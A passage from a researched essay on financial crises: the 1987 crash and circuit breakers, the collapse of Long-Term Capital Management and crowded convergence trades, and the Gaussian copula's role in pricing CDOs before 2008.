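Kyle and Obizhaeva's second step is the controversial one. They argue that large markets process new trades faster, so a day of trading in the whole market corresponds to many days of trading in one share. Selling a given fraction of a day's volume is therefore a much bigger event in the whole market than in a single share.

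The Dow fell by 32% from Wednesday morning to its low on Tuesday, so by this estimate insurers' sales account for about half of the fall. The estimate ranges from 12% to 17% depending on the period used to measure normal trading. The uncertainty is greater than that range suggests, because the same formula predicts a fall of 46% for the week of the 1929 crash, when the market fell 25%, and a fall of 0.6% for the brief "flash crash" of May 2010, when it fell 5%. The estimate supports the main conclusion of the Brady report, which Kyle had also worked on.

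Portfolio insurers probably caused a large part of the American fall, and half of it is a reasonable guess. They did not start it, and their selling can't explain much of the falls in Hong Kong or Sydney.

### Circuit breakers

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended circuit breakers, rules that pause trading after a large price move. Shares had rallied on October 20 while the futures market was shut, which gave the idea some support. In 1988 the New York and Chicago exchanges agreed to halt trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400.

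A halt gives buyers time to find money and work out what is happening, but the prospect of one can also make people sell sooner. *Financial Market Runs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2002) models investors who sell because they fear having to sell later at a worse price. An approaching halt can have a similar effect, as the rumors on the afternoon of October 19 had already suggested.

The rule was first used on October 27, 1997, and it went badly. The exchanges had raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but share prices had risen so much that 350 points was only about 4.5% of the Dow. Trading stopped for half an hour at 2:36 p.m. After it resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which triggered the second halt and ended the day's trading. The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds the next year. Under the rules in force since 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500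 pauses trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

On August 24, 2015, the index fell by about 5% at the opening, too little for a market-wide halt. But separate rules for individual securities triggered more than 1,200 five-minute trading pauses. Many were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Arbitrageurs normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its basket, but that morning some ETFs traded far below it. Cespa and Vives (2023) mention a suspicion that electronic trading has made markets more fragile, so that small changes can have large effects on liquidity. But they note that liquidity also vanished in the crash of 1987.

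China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 4, 2016, a 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The market hit both limits on the first day. On January 7 it hit both again within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that night. The two limits were so close that anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry.

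The American rules worked better in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 halted trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, and each time trading resumed in an orderly way after 15 minutes. The index never fell by 13%, which would have triggered a second halt. But on three of the four days it closed lower than it had been when the halt began. South Korea's exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes on August 5, 2024, after an 8% fall. Its main index closed 8.8% down that day and rose 3.3% the next.

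This record suggests that halts help sort out orders and payments, provided the limits are far apart and the market seldom reaches them. There is little sign that halts reduce how much forced sellers need to sell. The portfolio insurers of 1987 started selling again as soon as futures trading resumed.

### What was shared in 1987

Portfolio insurers shared a soft constraint. No lender or regulator required them to follow their programs, and the CFTC found that many firms abandoned the programs or sold less than the programs called for. The fall would probably have been worse if every firm had followed its program. Mutual funds that had to repay customers and investors who had to meet margin calls were under harder constraints, which had nothing to do with option theory.

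The shared position was American stock, which almost every large investor owned. Potential buyers, rather than the portfolio insurers, may have held the most important shared model. If Gennotte and Leland are right, these buyers all treated a falling price as a sign of bad news. That is sensible on most days, but on October 19 it kept them out of the market when the insurers needed someone to buy.

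## Long-Term Capital Management and the 1998 convergence trades

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and rich individuals. It lost over 90% of its capital between January and September 1998, according to the GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000). Fourteen banks and securities firms then put in $3.6 billion and took it over because they expected to lose more if it failed.

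The people who ran LTCM knew about forced selling. John Meriwether, who had led a famous group of bond traders at Salomon Brothers, started the fund in 1994. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, whose work on options underlay portfolio insurance. David Mullins had helped direct the task force that investigated the 1987 crash, and Gérard Gennotte had written the 1990 model of that crash with Leland. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie points out these connections in *Arbitrage*, a study based on interviews with LTCM's partners and their rivals.

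### A convergence trade

The US Treasury regularly issues new 30-year bonds. Investors pay a little extra for the newest one because it is the easiest to sell, so it yields slightly less than a bond issued some months earlier. In the 1990s this gap was seldom much more than 0.1 percentage points. It tends to shrink once the Treasury issues a newer bond. A convergence trade is a bet that a gap like this will close.

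Suppose a fund buys $1 billion of older bonds that yield 6.0% and shorts $1 billion of new ones that yield 5.9%. At these yields, a 30-year bond loses about 14% of its value when its yield rises by one percentage point. If all interest rates rise by a point, the fund loses about $140 million on the bonds it owns and gains about as much on the bonds it has shorted. If the gap between the two yields narrows from 0.10 points to 0.06, the fund gains about 0.04 × 14%, or 0.56%, of $1 billion, which is $5.6 million.

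Earning $5.6 million on $1 billion over several months is a return of only 0.56%, but the fund can borrow most of the money through a repo, a loan that uses the bonds as collateral. Lenders typically advanced about 98% of the value of a US government bond, and the remaining 2% is called the haircut. The fund puts in $20 million and might keep another $20 million in reserve against losses. Its leverage is then 25, and $5.6 million is a return of 14% on its own money, before the cost of borrowing the cash and the bonds. At leverage of 5, the return would be under 3%. But if the gap widens by 0.29 points, the fund loses its whole $40 million, even if the gap closes a year later.

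LTCM's real trades had similar arithmetic. MacKenzie describes one, a $5 billion position in government bonds and interest-rate swaps. In a swap, one party pays a fixed interest rate and the other a floating rate, both calculated on a notional sum that never changes hands. LTCM committed between $100 million and $125 million of its own money and made $35 million in eight months or less. The profit was 0.7% of the position and about 30% of the capital LTCM had committed.

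### The fund at the start of 1998

LTCM's investors earned about 20% after fees in 1994, 43% in 1995, 41% in 1996 and 17% in 1997. At the end of 1997 the fund returned $2.7 billion to them but kept its investments the same size. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators, reported in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that this left LTCM with $4.8 billion of capital and $129 billion of assets. Its assets were therefore about 27 times its capital. Without the payout, the ratio would have been about 17.

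Few hedge funds borrowed as much as LTCM, and most had leverage below 2. But LTCM's leverage of 27 was also the average for the five largest American investment banks at the end of 1998. About 80% of LTCM's balance sheet was in the government bonds of rich countries, which are among the safest assets.

LTCM also held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other price, with a notional value of $1.3 trillion. Notional value overstates the money at risk because it is only a basis for calculating payments, but it does show how big LTCM was in some markets. Its swaps alone were about 5% of the world total, according to the University of Houston's *Case Study*.

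LTCM told investors to expect its value to vary by about 20% a year, measured as a standard deviation. Its risk model estimated 14.5%, which was more cautious than the actual figure of 11%. Over five years, the correlations between LTCM's trades had typically been 0.1 or less, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving in step. The fund assumed a higher correlation of about 0.3 in its analyses. It also tested its portfolio against imagined disasters, such as a stock market crash or an Italian default, and set money aside in case lenders demanded bigger haircuts.

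### July to September

The selling started before the Russian default, which is usually blamed for it. Salomon still had an American arbitrage desk that held many of the same trades as LTCM. The desk had lost about $200 million for the year by June, and Sanford Weill, whose company had bought Salomon, shut it. Salomon announced the closure on July 7 and left another desk to sell the positions. That desk was not accountable for the losses, so it sold quickly. By the end of July, LTCM's capital was down to $4.1 billion.

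On August 17 Russia devalued the ruble and stopped paying its ruble debts, although many investors had assumed it would print the money to pay them. LTCM had little at stake in Russia, but banks and funds that had lost money there sold other investments to raise cash. Rumors also spread that the investment bank Lehman Brothers would fail. Investors rushed into the assets that were safest and easiest to sell, a move traders call a flight to quality. LTCM lost money because in most of its trades it had bought the riskier asset and shorted the safer one.

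On Friday, August 21, LTCM lost about $550 million. According to Roger Lowenstein, quoted by the Richmond Fed, the fund had thought it unlikely to lose more than $35 million in a day. That figure seems too low, because a yearly standard deviation of 14.5% implies ordinary daily swings of about $40 million, but the loss was still more than ten times that size. In all of August, LTCM lost $1.8 billion, or 44% of its capital.

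On September 2, Meriwether wrote to investors, reporting the loss and inviting them to put in more money, since wider gaps meant larger profits when they closed. The letter was on the internet within five minutes. Assets that LTCM was thought to own fell in price. Hurricane bonds, which pass the risk of storm damage from insurers to investors, fell 20% that day, although hurricanes had not become more likely.

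LTCM's leverage rose sharply as its capital shrank. The figures for September come from Finance Train's *Case Study*.

| 1998 | Capital | Assets | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | $4.8 billion | $129 billion | 27 |
| End of August | $2.3 billion | $125 billion | 54 |
| September 25 | $0.4 billion | over $100 billion | over 250 |

At the end of August, LTCM would have had to sell half its assets to return to leverage of 27, and the market had hardly any buyers.

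Fleming and Liu describe the rescue in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*. LTCM contacted the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on September 18, and the bank's staff visited two days later. On the morning of September 23, a group led by the investor Warren Buffett offered to buy out the fund's owners for $250 million and then add $3.75 billion. The offer lapsed at 12:30 p.m., reportedly for legal reasons. At about 6:00 p.m., fourteen of LTCM's creditors agreed to put in $3.625 billion for 90% of the fund. The previous owners kept 10%, worth about $400 million. The Federal Reserve hosted the talks but lent no money.

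Economists still disagree about whether the Federal Reserve should have become involved. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose a combined $3 billion to $5 billion if it defaulted. Haubrich (2007), in *Some Lessons on the Rescue of Long-Term Capital Management*, quotes Fed chairman Alan Greenspan, who put the chance of a wider collapse "significantly below 50 percent" but found it worrying enough to act. Haubrich also cites research showing that the banks involved could still borrow overnight without collateral in early September, so other lenders evidently did not expect them to fail. The greater danger was probably a rush to sell LTCM's collateral.

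### Where LTCM lost the money

Two kinds of trade caused almost two-thirds of the losses, according to the breakdown by Finance Train.

| Trade | Loss |
|---|---|
| Swaps | $1.6 billion |
| Stock market volatility | $1.3 billion |
| Russia and other emerging markets | $430 million |
| Bets on the direction of prices in rich countries | $371 million |
| Pairs of related shares | $286 million |
| Bonds of different maturities | $215 million |
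| Shares in the S&P 500 | $203 million |
| High-risk corporate bonds | $100 million |

LTCM lost money on swaps because it had bet that swap spreads in the United States and Britain would narrow, and they widened. A swap spread is the gap between the fixed rate on a swap and the yield on a government bond of similar maturity.

The volatility trade descended from portfolio insurance. In 1997 banks were selling savers products that followed the stock market but had a guaranteed floor. The banks hedged by buying five-year options, and LTCM was a large seller. The volatility assumed in an option's price is called its implied volatility. For these options it was 20% a year or more, while the American market's actual volatility had been 10% to 13%. LTCM expected to profit from the difference if it kept the position until the options expired, but it had to hand over collateral whenever their price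 rose before then.

### Models built on calm years

Jorion (2000) argues in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* that LTCM badly underestimated its risks because it relied on a short stretch of recent history and concentrated its bets. The fund used the same table of volatilities and correlations to choose its trades and to measure their risk. If a calm period made a trade look safer than it was, LTCM would take a larger position and also understate its risk. Jorion compares the resulting portfolio to selling options, which earns small, steady gains but occasionally leads to a huge loss.

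During the crisis the correlations between LTCM's trades jumped to about 0.7. A simple formula shows how much this matters. If a fund has n trades of equal size, each with standard deviation s, and every pair has correlation r, then the standard deviation of the whole is

s × √(n + n(n − 1)r).

MacKenzie lists 13 major positions. With n = 13, the portfolio's standard deviation is 5.3s at a correlation of 0.1, 7.7s at 0.3 and 11.1s at 0.7. The jump to 0.7 therefore doubled the risk suggested by past data (0.1), but raised the risk LTCM had allowed for (0.3) by only about 43%. That would take the yearly standard deviation from 14.5% to about 21%, or 6% a month. A loss of 44% in a month is still seven times as large.

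Underestimated correlations are therefore only part of the answer. Individual prices also moved much further than LTCM expected. Its model put the annual standard deviation of the American swap spread at 0.15 percentage points, but the average spread rose by 0.23 points between early summer and September.

Better data might have helped LTCM, but probably not enough. Its trades had little in common economically. If they fell together because the same investors now owned them all, older records would not have shown the danger, because this shared ownership was new.

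### The copied trades

Meriwether had imitators even while he was at Salomon. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs from 1985 to 1987, told MacKenzie that when Salomon bought a mortgage bond that looked barely worth having, rivals assumed that Salomon's model gave it a higher value. They then adjusted their own models until they got a similar answer.

The copying grew after LTCM became famous. Managers asked their traders why they could not make as much as LTCM. In January 1998 a new fund called Convergence Asset Management raised $700 million in a month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. LTCM tried to hide each trade by using different dealers for its two halves, but a dealer who saw one half could often guess the other.

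Some of LTCM's trades were widely known, and traders already regarded one of them, involving Royal Dutch and Shell, as a classic. The two companies split the income of a single oil group 60:40, so their shares should have had a fixed relative price. In 1997 Royal Dutch was about 8% too expensive relative to Shell. LTCM shorted Royal Dutch and bought Shell, expecting a change in British tax law to reduce the difference. During the crisis the difference at times exceeded 17%.

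MacKenzie argues that by 1998, other banks and hedge funds together held much of the same portfolio as LTCM, though no one firm held all of it. When some of them sold, the others lost money and sold too. This is hard to test because a flight to quality would have hurt most of these trades even if nobody had copied them. MacKenzie therefore looked for markets where the two explanations predict different results. The next table gives average swap spreads in hundredths of a percentage point.

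| Country | LTCM's bet | June–July | September | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Narrower spread | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| United States | Narrower spread | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| France | Wider spread | 17 | 23 | 6 |

Swap spreads widened far more where LTCM and its imitators had bet on them narrowing and now had to close their positions. Fear of bank failures should have widened spreads everywhere, but the spread barely moved in France, where LTCM had made the opposite bet and should have made a large profit in a flight to quality.

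Option prices show a similar pattern. Implied volatility rose by 7 to 10 percentage points in the five markets where LTCM had sold five-year options, but by less than 5 points in Japan, where it had not sold them. MacKenzie found usable prices for nine of the 13 major positions. All nine fit his account, but five of them do not fit a flight to quality alone.

He also compares 1998 with September 2001, when the terrorist attacks caused another flight to quality. By then the money in such trades was perhaps a tenth of what it had been. Meriwether's new fund, JWM Partners, had similar but much smaller positions and roughly broke even that month.

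This is good evidence that crowding made the losses worse, but it has limits. Nobody has a full record of what the other firms held, so MacKenzie used LTCM's portfolio as a stand-in for theirs. The price data came from JWM Partners, and several of his sources were former LTCM partners, who look better if their imitators were to blame. LTCM was also large enough to move some of these prices by itself. MacKenzie acknowledges that September's prices would have followed the same pattern if traders had simply avoided whatever they thought LTCM owned.

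It may also be too simple to say that traders copied one another. Beunza and Stark, in *Reflexivity and Systemic Risk in Quantitative Finance*, find that arbitrage traders check their own models against their rivals' positions. This is sensible for each trader, but if enough of them have overlooked the same problem, their similar positions will wrongly reassure them all.

### Lenders and other traders

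The President's Working Group on Financial Markets put more weight on the role of LTCM's lenders. About 75 firms lent to the fund through repos, and about 50 traded derivatives with it, but hardly any knew how large its total positions were. They accepted little information because the partners were famous and the business was profitable. Most took enough collateral to cover what LTCM currently owed them, but not what it might owe after a sudden price move.

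MacKenzie thinks leverage explains almost nothing about the crisis. He has a point, because convergence trades earn little without leverage, and the large investment banks were just as leveraged. But the amount of leverage still mattered. If LTCM had kept the $2.7 billion it returned to investors, the same losses would have left it with about $3 billion in late September. It would have been badly hurt, but its lenders would have had much less reason to panic.

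LTCM's counterparties panicked, and some had an incentive to make things worse. When the market price of an illiquid contract is unclear, the two sides have to agree on one, and that price determines who sends collateral to whom. Banks that had bought options from LTCM expected it to fail, so they chose high prices to collect as much collateral as they could. LTCM could have asked three other dealers for a price, but those dealers also expected it to fail. Its option trades lost about $1 billion in September, nearly half of its losses that month.

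Other traders could profit by guessing what LTCM had to do next. Cai (2003), in *Was There Front Running During the LTCM Crisis?*, studied transaction records for Treasury bond futures. Orders that closely matched LTCM's came through a single clearing firm, and market-makers traded in the same direction one or two minutes before those orders. The market-makers lost more after the rescue, when LTCM no longer had to trade in a hurry, than they had gained before it.

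Lenders and rivals turned on LTCM mainly in September, after its losses became public, so they cannot account for much of the 44% loss in August. Russia's default and the similar trades held by many other investors explain that loss better. The run by lenders then brought the fund close to bankruptcy.

### After the rescue

Investors stayed nervous until the Federal Reserve made an emergency cut in interest rates on October 15. LTCM's new owners sold its positions gradually. Fleming and Liu report that the new owners had recovered their $3.6 billion by the end of 1999. The gap between Royal Dutch and Shell closed in the spring of 2001.

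LTCM was right about the eventual value of at least some of its trades, but it misjudged how far prices could move first and whether it could survive until they came back. Being right about eventual value is of little use to a fund with 27-to-1 leverage if interim losses can wipe it out.

The encyclopedia article *Long Term Capital Management* reports that one of JWM's funds lost 44% between September 2007 and February 2009, even though it borrowed less than LTCM had. Meriwether closed the fund in July 2009.

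### Recommendations without much force

In April 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets called excessive leverage the central problem but did not propose a limit on it. A single limit would treat a fund holding Treasury bonds the same as one holding risky shares, and it might push managers into derivatives or more speculative trades. The group also worried that direct regulation would drive funds offshore, as American Banker's *Clinton Panel* reported. The group mentioned capital requirements for hedge funds only as an option if milder measures failed.

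Those measures relied mostly on disclosure and on lenders' self-interest. Large hedge funds would publish quarterly reports that included a measure of their market risk. Public companies would disclose their exposure to highly leveraged firms. Banks would test how their loans might fare in a crisis, and regulators would get more power to inspect the unregulated affiliates of securities and futures firms. The group recognized that this approach had a weakness, because lenders have good reason to protect themselves but none to protect the rest of the market.

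The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, argued in *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that regulators had examined individual firms and markets but paid too little attention to the links between them.

Bank regulators issued new guidance, and twelve large banks and securities firms formed a group to write voluntary standards. But Congress never required hedge funds to publish the quarterly reports, and regular confidential reporting to regulators came only after the 2008 crisis. In January 2008 the GAO was still calling for "continued attention" to market discipline in another report, listed in LegiStorm's *Long Term Capital Management Fund*.

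One recommendation did become law in 2005, when Congress strengthened the right of a bankrupt firm's trading partners to cancel their contracts and sell its collateral immediately. This right protects each partner, but if many use it together, they cause the kind of rushed sale that the Federal Reserve feared in 1998.

### Shared trades and separate limits

These investors mainly shared a position, and the constraints that made them sell varied more than the rules that portfolio insurers had followed in 1987. Managers at a cautious British bank disliked the daily swings in a swap trade and ordered their traders out. Many hedge funds expected their investors to leave after a loss of about 15%. Some trading desks reached their value-at-risk limits, and LTCM had to keep finding collateral. One firm's sales could push another to the point where it would also sell.

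A shared model mattered less. Many of these firms trusted recent data too much, and some had adjusted their mortgage models to match Salomon's. But anyone could see the gap between Royal Dutch and Shell by looking up their share prices, so a greater variety of models would probably not have stopped firms from crowding into the trade.

LTCM's partners assumed that if price gaps widened, other arbitrageurs would see a bargain and buy. That assumption failed because by August 1998 many of those arbitrageurs already held the same positions and were trying to sell them. LTCM's investors had agreed to leave their money in the fund for at least three years, but its lenders could ask for more collateral every day.

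## The Gaussian copula and default correlation, 2000 to 2007

LTCM lost money when trades that it had treated as nearly unrelated fell together. From the late 1990s, banks sold collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), each a set of claims on a pool of loans or bonds. The safety of a CDO depended directly on default correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default together. Most of the market came to price CDOs with one family of models, the Gaussian copula, which a popular account later blamed for the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

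### Pooling and tranching

To create a CDO, a bank sets up a separate company or trust, which buys a pool of loans or bonds. It raises the money by selling investors slices of the pool, called tranches. The lowest slice, the equity tranche, takes the first losses when borrowers default. The mezzanine tranche above it loses money only after the equity tranche is wiped out, and the senior tranche loses money only after both are wiped out. Investors in the lower tranches earn more interest because they take more risk.

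Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) explain the effect with two bonds in *The Economics of Structured Finance*. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and pays $1 if it doesn't. A junior tranche pays $1 only if both bonds survive, and a senior tranche pays $1 unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time and the junior one 19%. With three such bonds and three tranches, the top tranche fails 0.1% of the time and the middle one 2.8%, so two of the three tranches are safer than the underlying bonds.

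Tranching changes who bears the losses, but not the expected loss on the whole pool. If the two bonds always default together, the senior tranche also fails 10% of the time, so it is no safer than either bond.

### The one-factor model

A real pool might contain 100 companies, and nobody can list the chance of every combination of defaults. The one-factor model simplifies the problem by giving each borrower a score for its financial condition:

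X = √r × M + √(1 − r) × Z.

M is the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and Z is the borrower's own luck. They are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The square roots ensure that X also follows a standard bell curve and that any two borrowers' scores have correlation r. At r = 0 only the borrower's own luck matters, and at r = 1 all borrowers have the same score.

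A borrower defaults if X falls below a threshold, which the modeler sets to match the borrower's probability of default, p. For p = 5%, the threshold is −1.645, because 5% of draws from the bell curve fall below it.

For a given state of the economy, defaults depend only on luck and are therefore independent. In a very large pool the luck averages out, so the share of borrowers that default depends only on M:

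share defaulting = N((N⁻¹(p) − √r × M) / √(1 − r)).

N is the bell-curve probability used earlier for portfolio insurance, and N⁻¹ is its inverse. If lenders recover nothing from a defaulted loan, this share is also the pool's loss. The loss exceeds a level x whenever M is low enough, and the chance of that is

P(loss > x) = N((N⁻¹(p) − √(1 − r) × N⁻¹(x)) / √r).

If a pool has expected defaults of 5%, a tranche that loses money once losses pass 15% has a 0.2% chance of doing so at r = 0.05 and a chance of almost 8% at r = 0.30. N⁻¹(0.15) is −1.036, so the expression in brackets is (−1.645 + 0.975 × 1.036) / 0.2236, or about −2.84, at r = 0.05, and (−1.645 + 0.837 × 1.036) / 0.548, or −1.42, at r = 0.30.

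| Correlation r | Chance of losses below 1% | Chance of losses above 15% | Chance of losses above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
| 0.10 | 4% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 0.20 | 16% | 5.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.30 | 29% | 7.8% | 1.4% |

The average loss is 5% in every row. A higher correlation makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, which helps the equity tranche and hurts the senior one. For a given default rate, a senior tranche's safety therefore depends mostly on correlation.

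An error in the default rate matters just as much. At r = 0.05, raising p from 5% to 10% increases the chance of a hit from 0.2% to about 11%. But people had long records of how often companies defaulted and very little evidence of how often they defaulted together, so they had to guess the correlation.

### David Li's paper

The large-pool formula is older than the CDO boom. In *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) trace it to the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek. In the 1980s he worked for a firm that wanted banks to swap some of their loans for shares in a larger, more varied pool. The banks weren't interested, but the mathematics circulated privately. In 1997 J.P. Morgan released CreditMetrics, which used the same approach but allowed each company its own default probability and relied on computer simulation.

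These models covered a single period, such as a year, and did not specify when in that period a company would default. David Li, a statistician at a Canadian bank, needed to model that timing to price contracts that ran for many years. He had trained as an actuary and knew of research on "broken heart" syndrome, the tendency of people to die soon after their spouses. Actuaries had modeled this tendency with a copula, a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. Allowing for the link between spouses' deaths cut the value of a joint annuity by about 5%.

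Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, treated a company's default like a death. For each company, a trader uses the market prices of its bonds to estimate F(t), the probability that it will default by year t. The Gaussian copula then gives the probability that company A defaults by year s and company B by year t as

N₂(N⁻¹(F_A(s)), N⁻¹(F_B(t)); r),

where N₂ is the two-variable version of the bell curve, with correlation r. The same method works for any number of companies.

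In his paper, Li priced a contract that pays $1 if any of five companies defaults within two years. With a default rate of about 10% a year for each company, the contract is worth $0.58 if defaults are independent and $0.16 if the companies always default together.

Li wrote that the problem of joining the probabilities "has no unique solution". Many joint distributions fit the same individual probabilities but can give very different chances of a disaster. The Gaussian version had the advantage of familiarity. Li showed that CreditMetrics, which many firms already had, used a Gaussian copula without calling it one.

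Li also preferred market prices to records of past defaults, because a trading desk's profits depend on today's prices and because rating agencies had been slow to react to the Asian crisis of the late 1990s. Using market prices made sense for one desk, but it meant that a calm market would lower every user's estimate of default risk at the same time.

### A common language

In the early 2000s banks began selling synthetic CDOs, contracts that use credit default swaps to copy the gains and losses of a tranche without holding any bonds. In a credit default swap, the buyer of protection pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named company defaults. *How a Formula Ignited Market That Burned Some Big Investors* (Whitehouse, 2005) reports that J.P. Morgan expected synthetic CDOs to cover $2 trillion of American corporate bonds by the end of 2005, up from less than $400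 billion four years earlier.

Banks had to keep adjusting their hedges on these contracts, often daily, and simulation was too slow. At one bank the calculations took over 40 hours. The one-factor model was popular largely because it avoided simulation.

In 2003 and 2004 the banks also set up standard tranches on fixed lists of companies, such as 125 large North American ones. These tranches had market prices, so traders could run the model backwards to find the correlation that would produce each price. They called this implied correlation, by analogy with the implied volatility of options. It let them compare two complicated CDOs by a single number, but only if both sides used much the same model. One trader compared using different models to a conversation between people who speak different languages.

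Correlation quotes were never exact. Two banks could enter the same correlation and get slightly different prices, because their programs did the calculations differently. J.P. Morgan tried to solve this in 2004 by promoting Vasicek's simple formula, which fits in a spreadsheet, as a quoting convention. Rival banks told customers that J.P. Morgan had an inaccurate model, and the effort failed in the United States. By 2006 traders were abandoning correlation quotes for standard tranches, but they still used them to negotiate complex deals. If two sides agreed on an implied correlation of 12% in the evening, they could work out a fair price the next morning even if the market had moved overnight.

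Tranche prices also suggested that the model was wrong. All tranches of a CDO depend on the same companies, so they should all have the same implied correlation. But the model always needed a higher correlation to match the prices of senior tranches than those of mezzanine ones, and traders put up with the mismatch. *CDS index tranches and the pricing of credit risk correlations* (Amato and Gyntelberg, March 2005) described the modeling of these correlations as "not yet fully developed".

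### The losses of May 2005

Two months later, many holders of one popular trade lost money at the same time. Banks had sold customers many synthetic mezzanine tranches, which left the banks with more mezzanine protection than they wanted. They sold some of it to hedge funds, which paid for it by selling protection on the equity tranche.

In a typical trade described by Whitehouse, a fund promised to cover the first $10 million of losses on a pool in return for $3.5 million upfront and $500,000 a year. To hedge, it bought protection on $20 million of a safer tranche for $415,000 a year. The two-to-one ratio came from the model. If the whole market became more worried about defaults, the fund's gain on the second contract would roughly cover its loss on the first.

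The hedge worked only if the outlook for all the companies changed together. On May 5, the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford to junk, while the outlook for most other companies barely changed. Two defaults could badly damage an equity tranche without reaching the mezzanine tranche above it. Within two weeks, the upfront price of equity protection rose from $3.5 million to about $6.5 million. A fund that wanted to get out had lost about $3 million on the equity side of the trade and made little on the other.

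Patel, in *Crisis of correlation*, reports that credit traders had widely expected the downgrade, but that most did not foresee its effect on the market for tranches. The funds' own trading explains much of that effect. To leave the trade, a fund had to buy equity protection and sell mezzanine protection. Each exit therefore raised the price of equity protection and lowered the price of mezzanine protection, and the remaining funds lost money on both. Packer and Wooldridge (2005), in *Overview*, a review for the Bank for International Settlements, note that in early May the price of mezzanine protection sometimes fell as protection on the whole index became more expensive, a possibility that hedge ratios based on the model did not account for.

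Implied correlation on the equity tranche dropped from 20–25% to 10–15%, according to GlobalCapital's *Plummeting Implied Correlation Skewers Dealer CDO Valuations*, and some dealers' models produced negative figures. On some days no correlation value could reproduce the market's prices. Yet Schaefer, Acharya and Zhang found in *Liquidity Risk and Correlation Risk* that the prices of corporate debt in all industries, not just car making, were moving together unusually closely. Implied correlation was supposed to measure how closely companies' fortunes were linked, but that month it probably had more to do with hedge funds trying to exit their trades.

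One fund, GLG Credit, lost about 14.5% in May. Its manager told investors that the market's reaction had been too improbable for the fund's risk model to capture. Packer and Wooldridge compared the episode to 1998 because many leveraged investors had similar positions and some had to sell to meet margin calls. But the episode was far smaller than 1998 and hardly spread to other markets. Hedge funds were borrowing less than in 1998, and the economy was healthy. Credit markets recovered over the summer.

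A market participant whom MacKenzie and Spears interviewed in January 2007 denied that the funds had believed the model too much, saying that everyone knew the hedge worked only "if nothing else changes". That is easy to say in hindsight, but by 2005 some traders' whole job was to bet on changes in implied correlation, so the risk can't have been a secret. It was much harder to know how many other funds had the same trade.

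### Who or what was to blame

*The Formula that Killed Wall Street* (Salmon, 2009) made Li's work famous after the much larger crisis of 2007 and 2008. Salmon argued that the formula had been instrumental in causing the losses. Traders, banks, rating agencies and regulators had all adopted it, and it was making so much money that they ignored warnings about its limits. Li had himself warned Whitehouse in 2005 that the greatest danger came when people believed everything the model produced.

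MacKenzie, whose study of LTCM appears above, and his colleague Taylor Spears found a different problem. They drew on 114 interviews with people in the credit markets, including 29 with quants, who build financial models. They interviewed eight of the quants before the crisis, and five of those gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, including three who had helped develop it. The fifth partly defended the model but admitted that it made extreme events look too rare. Five people is a small sample, and the losses of May 2005 may have lowered their opinion of it. But they spoke before there was a crisis to distance themselves from, which makes their criticism more credible than criticism made after 2008.

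MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, found that the model's users distrusted it but kept using it largely because of accounting and pay. Suppose a bank sells a client a ten-year contract for $100 million and values it at $95 million. The trader wants the bank to record the whole $5 million profit immediately, because this year's bonus depends on it. If the accountants doubt the valuation, the bank may record only $500,000 a year, and most traders will have left long before the tenth year. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, auditors became much stricter about such profits. They wanted to see that the inputs came from market prices and that the bank had hedged the deal, and an implied correlation from the standard model satisfied them.

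Hedging also pushed traders toward the standard model. Risk controllers checked traders' hedges against it, so a trader who used a better model would appear to be taking unauthorized risks. The better hedges might also lose money for years, because everyone else was still setting prices with the old model. Every month, a service called Totem asked banks to price the same hypothetical CDOs and told them how their answers compared with the average. A bank's accountants were satisfied if its prices were close to that average.

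J.P. Morgan's staff developed the version of the Gaussian copula that became standard, but the bank adopted it internally only about a year later, because everyone else had. MacKenzie and Spears found one bank that used a very different model, but its accountants still looked at the Gaussian figures for reference. The data scientist O'Neil responded to this research in *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game* (2012) and welcomed its attention to the politics of being a quant.

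The trading desks that used the model lost money in the crisis, but one interviewee put the losses he had heard about at around $1 billion, which a large bank can survive. The ruinous losses came from CDOs made of mortgage securities, which rating agencies assessed with simpler models related to Li's. So Salmon was probably wrong to single out Li's formula, though the wider family of models contributed to the crisis.

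### Small errors in a pool of tranches

CDOs made of mortgage securities were especially fragile because those securities were often already tranches of other pools. Coval and colleagues simulated what happens when a bank pools tranches and slices them again. They started with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and lenders recovered half of what a defaulting borrower owed. The correlation between defaults was 0.20 within each pool and zero between pools.

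The mezzanine tranche of each pool took losses between 6% and 12%. It had about a 2% chance of losing money, which earned it BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. The 40 mezzanine tranches were then combined into a new pool, which was also divided at 6% and 12%. Everything above the first 6% now qualified for AAA, the highest rating, so 94% of a pool of BBB− securities was rated as safe as the best government bonds.

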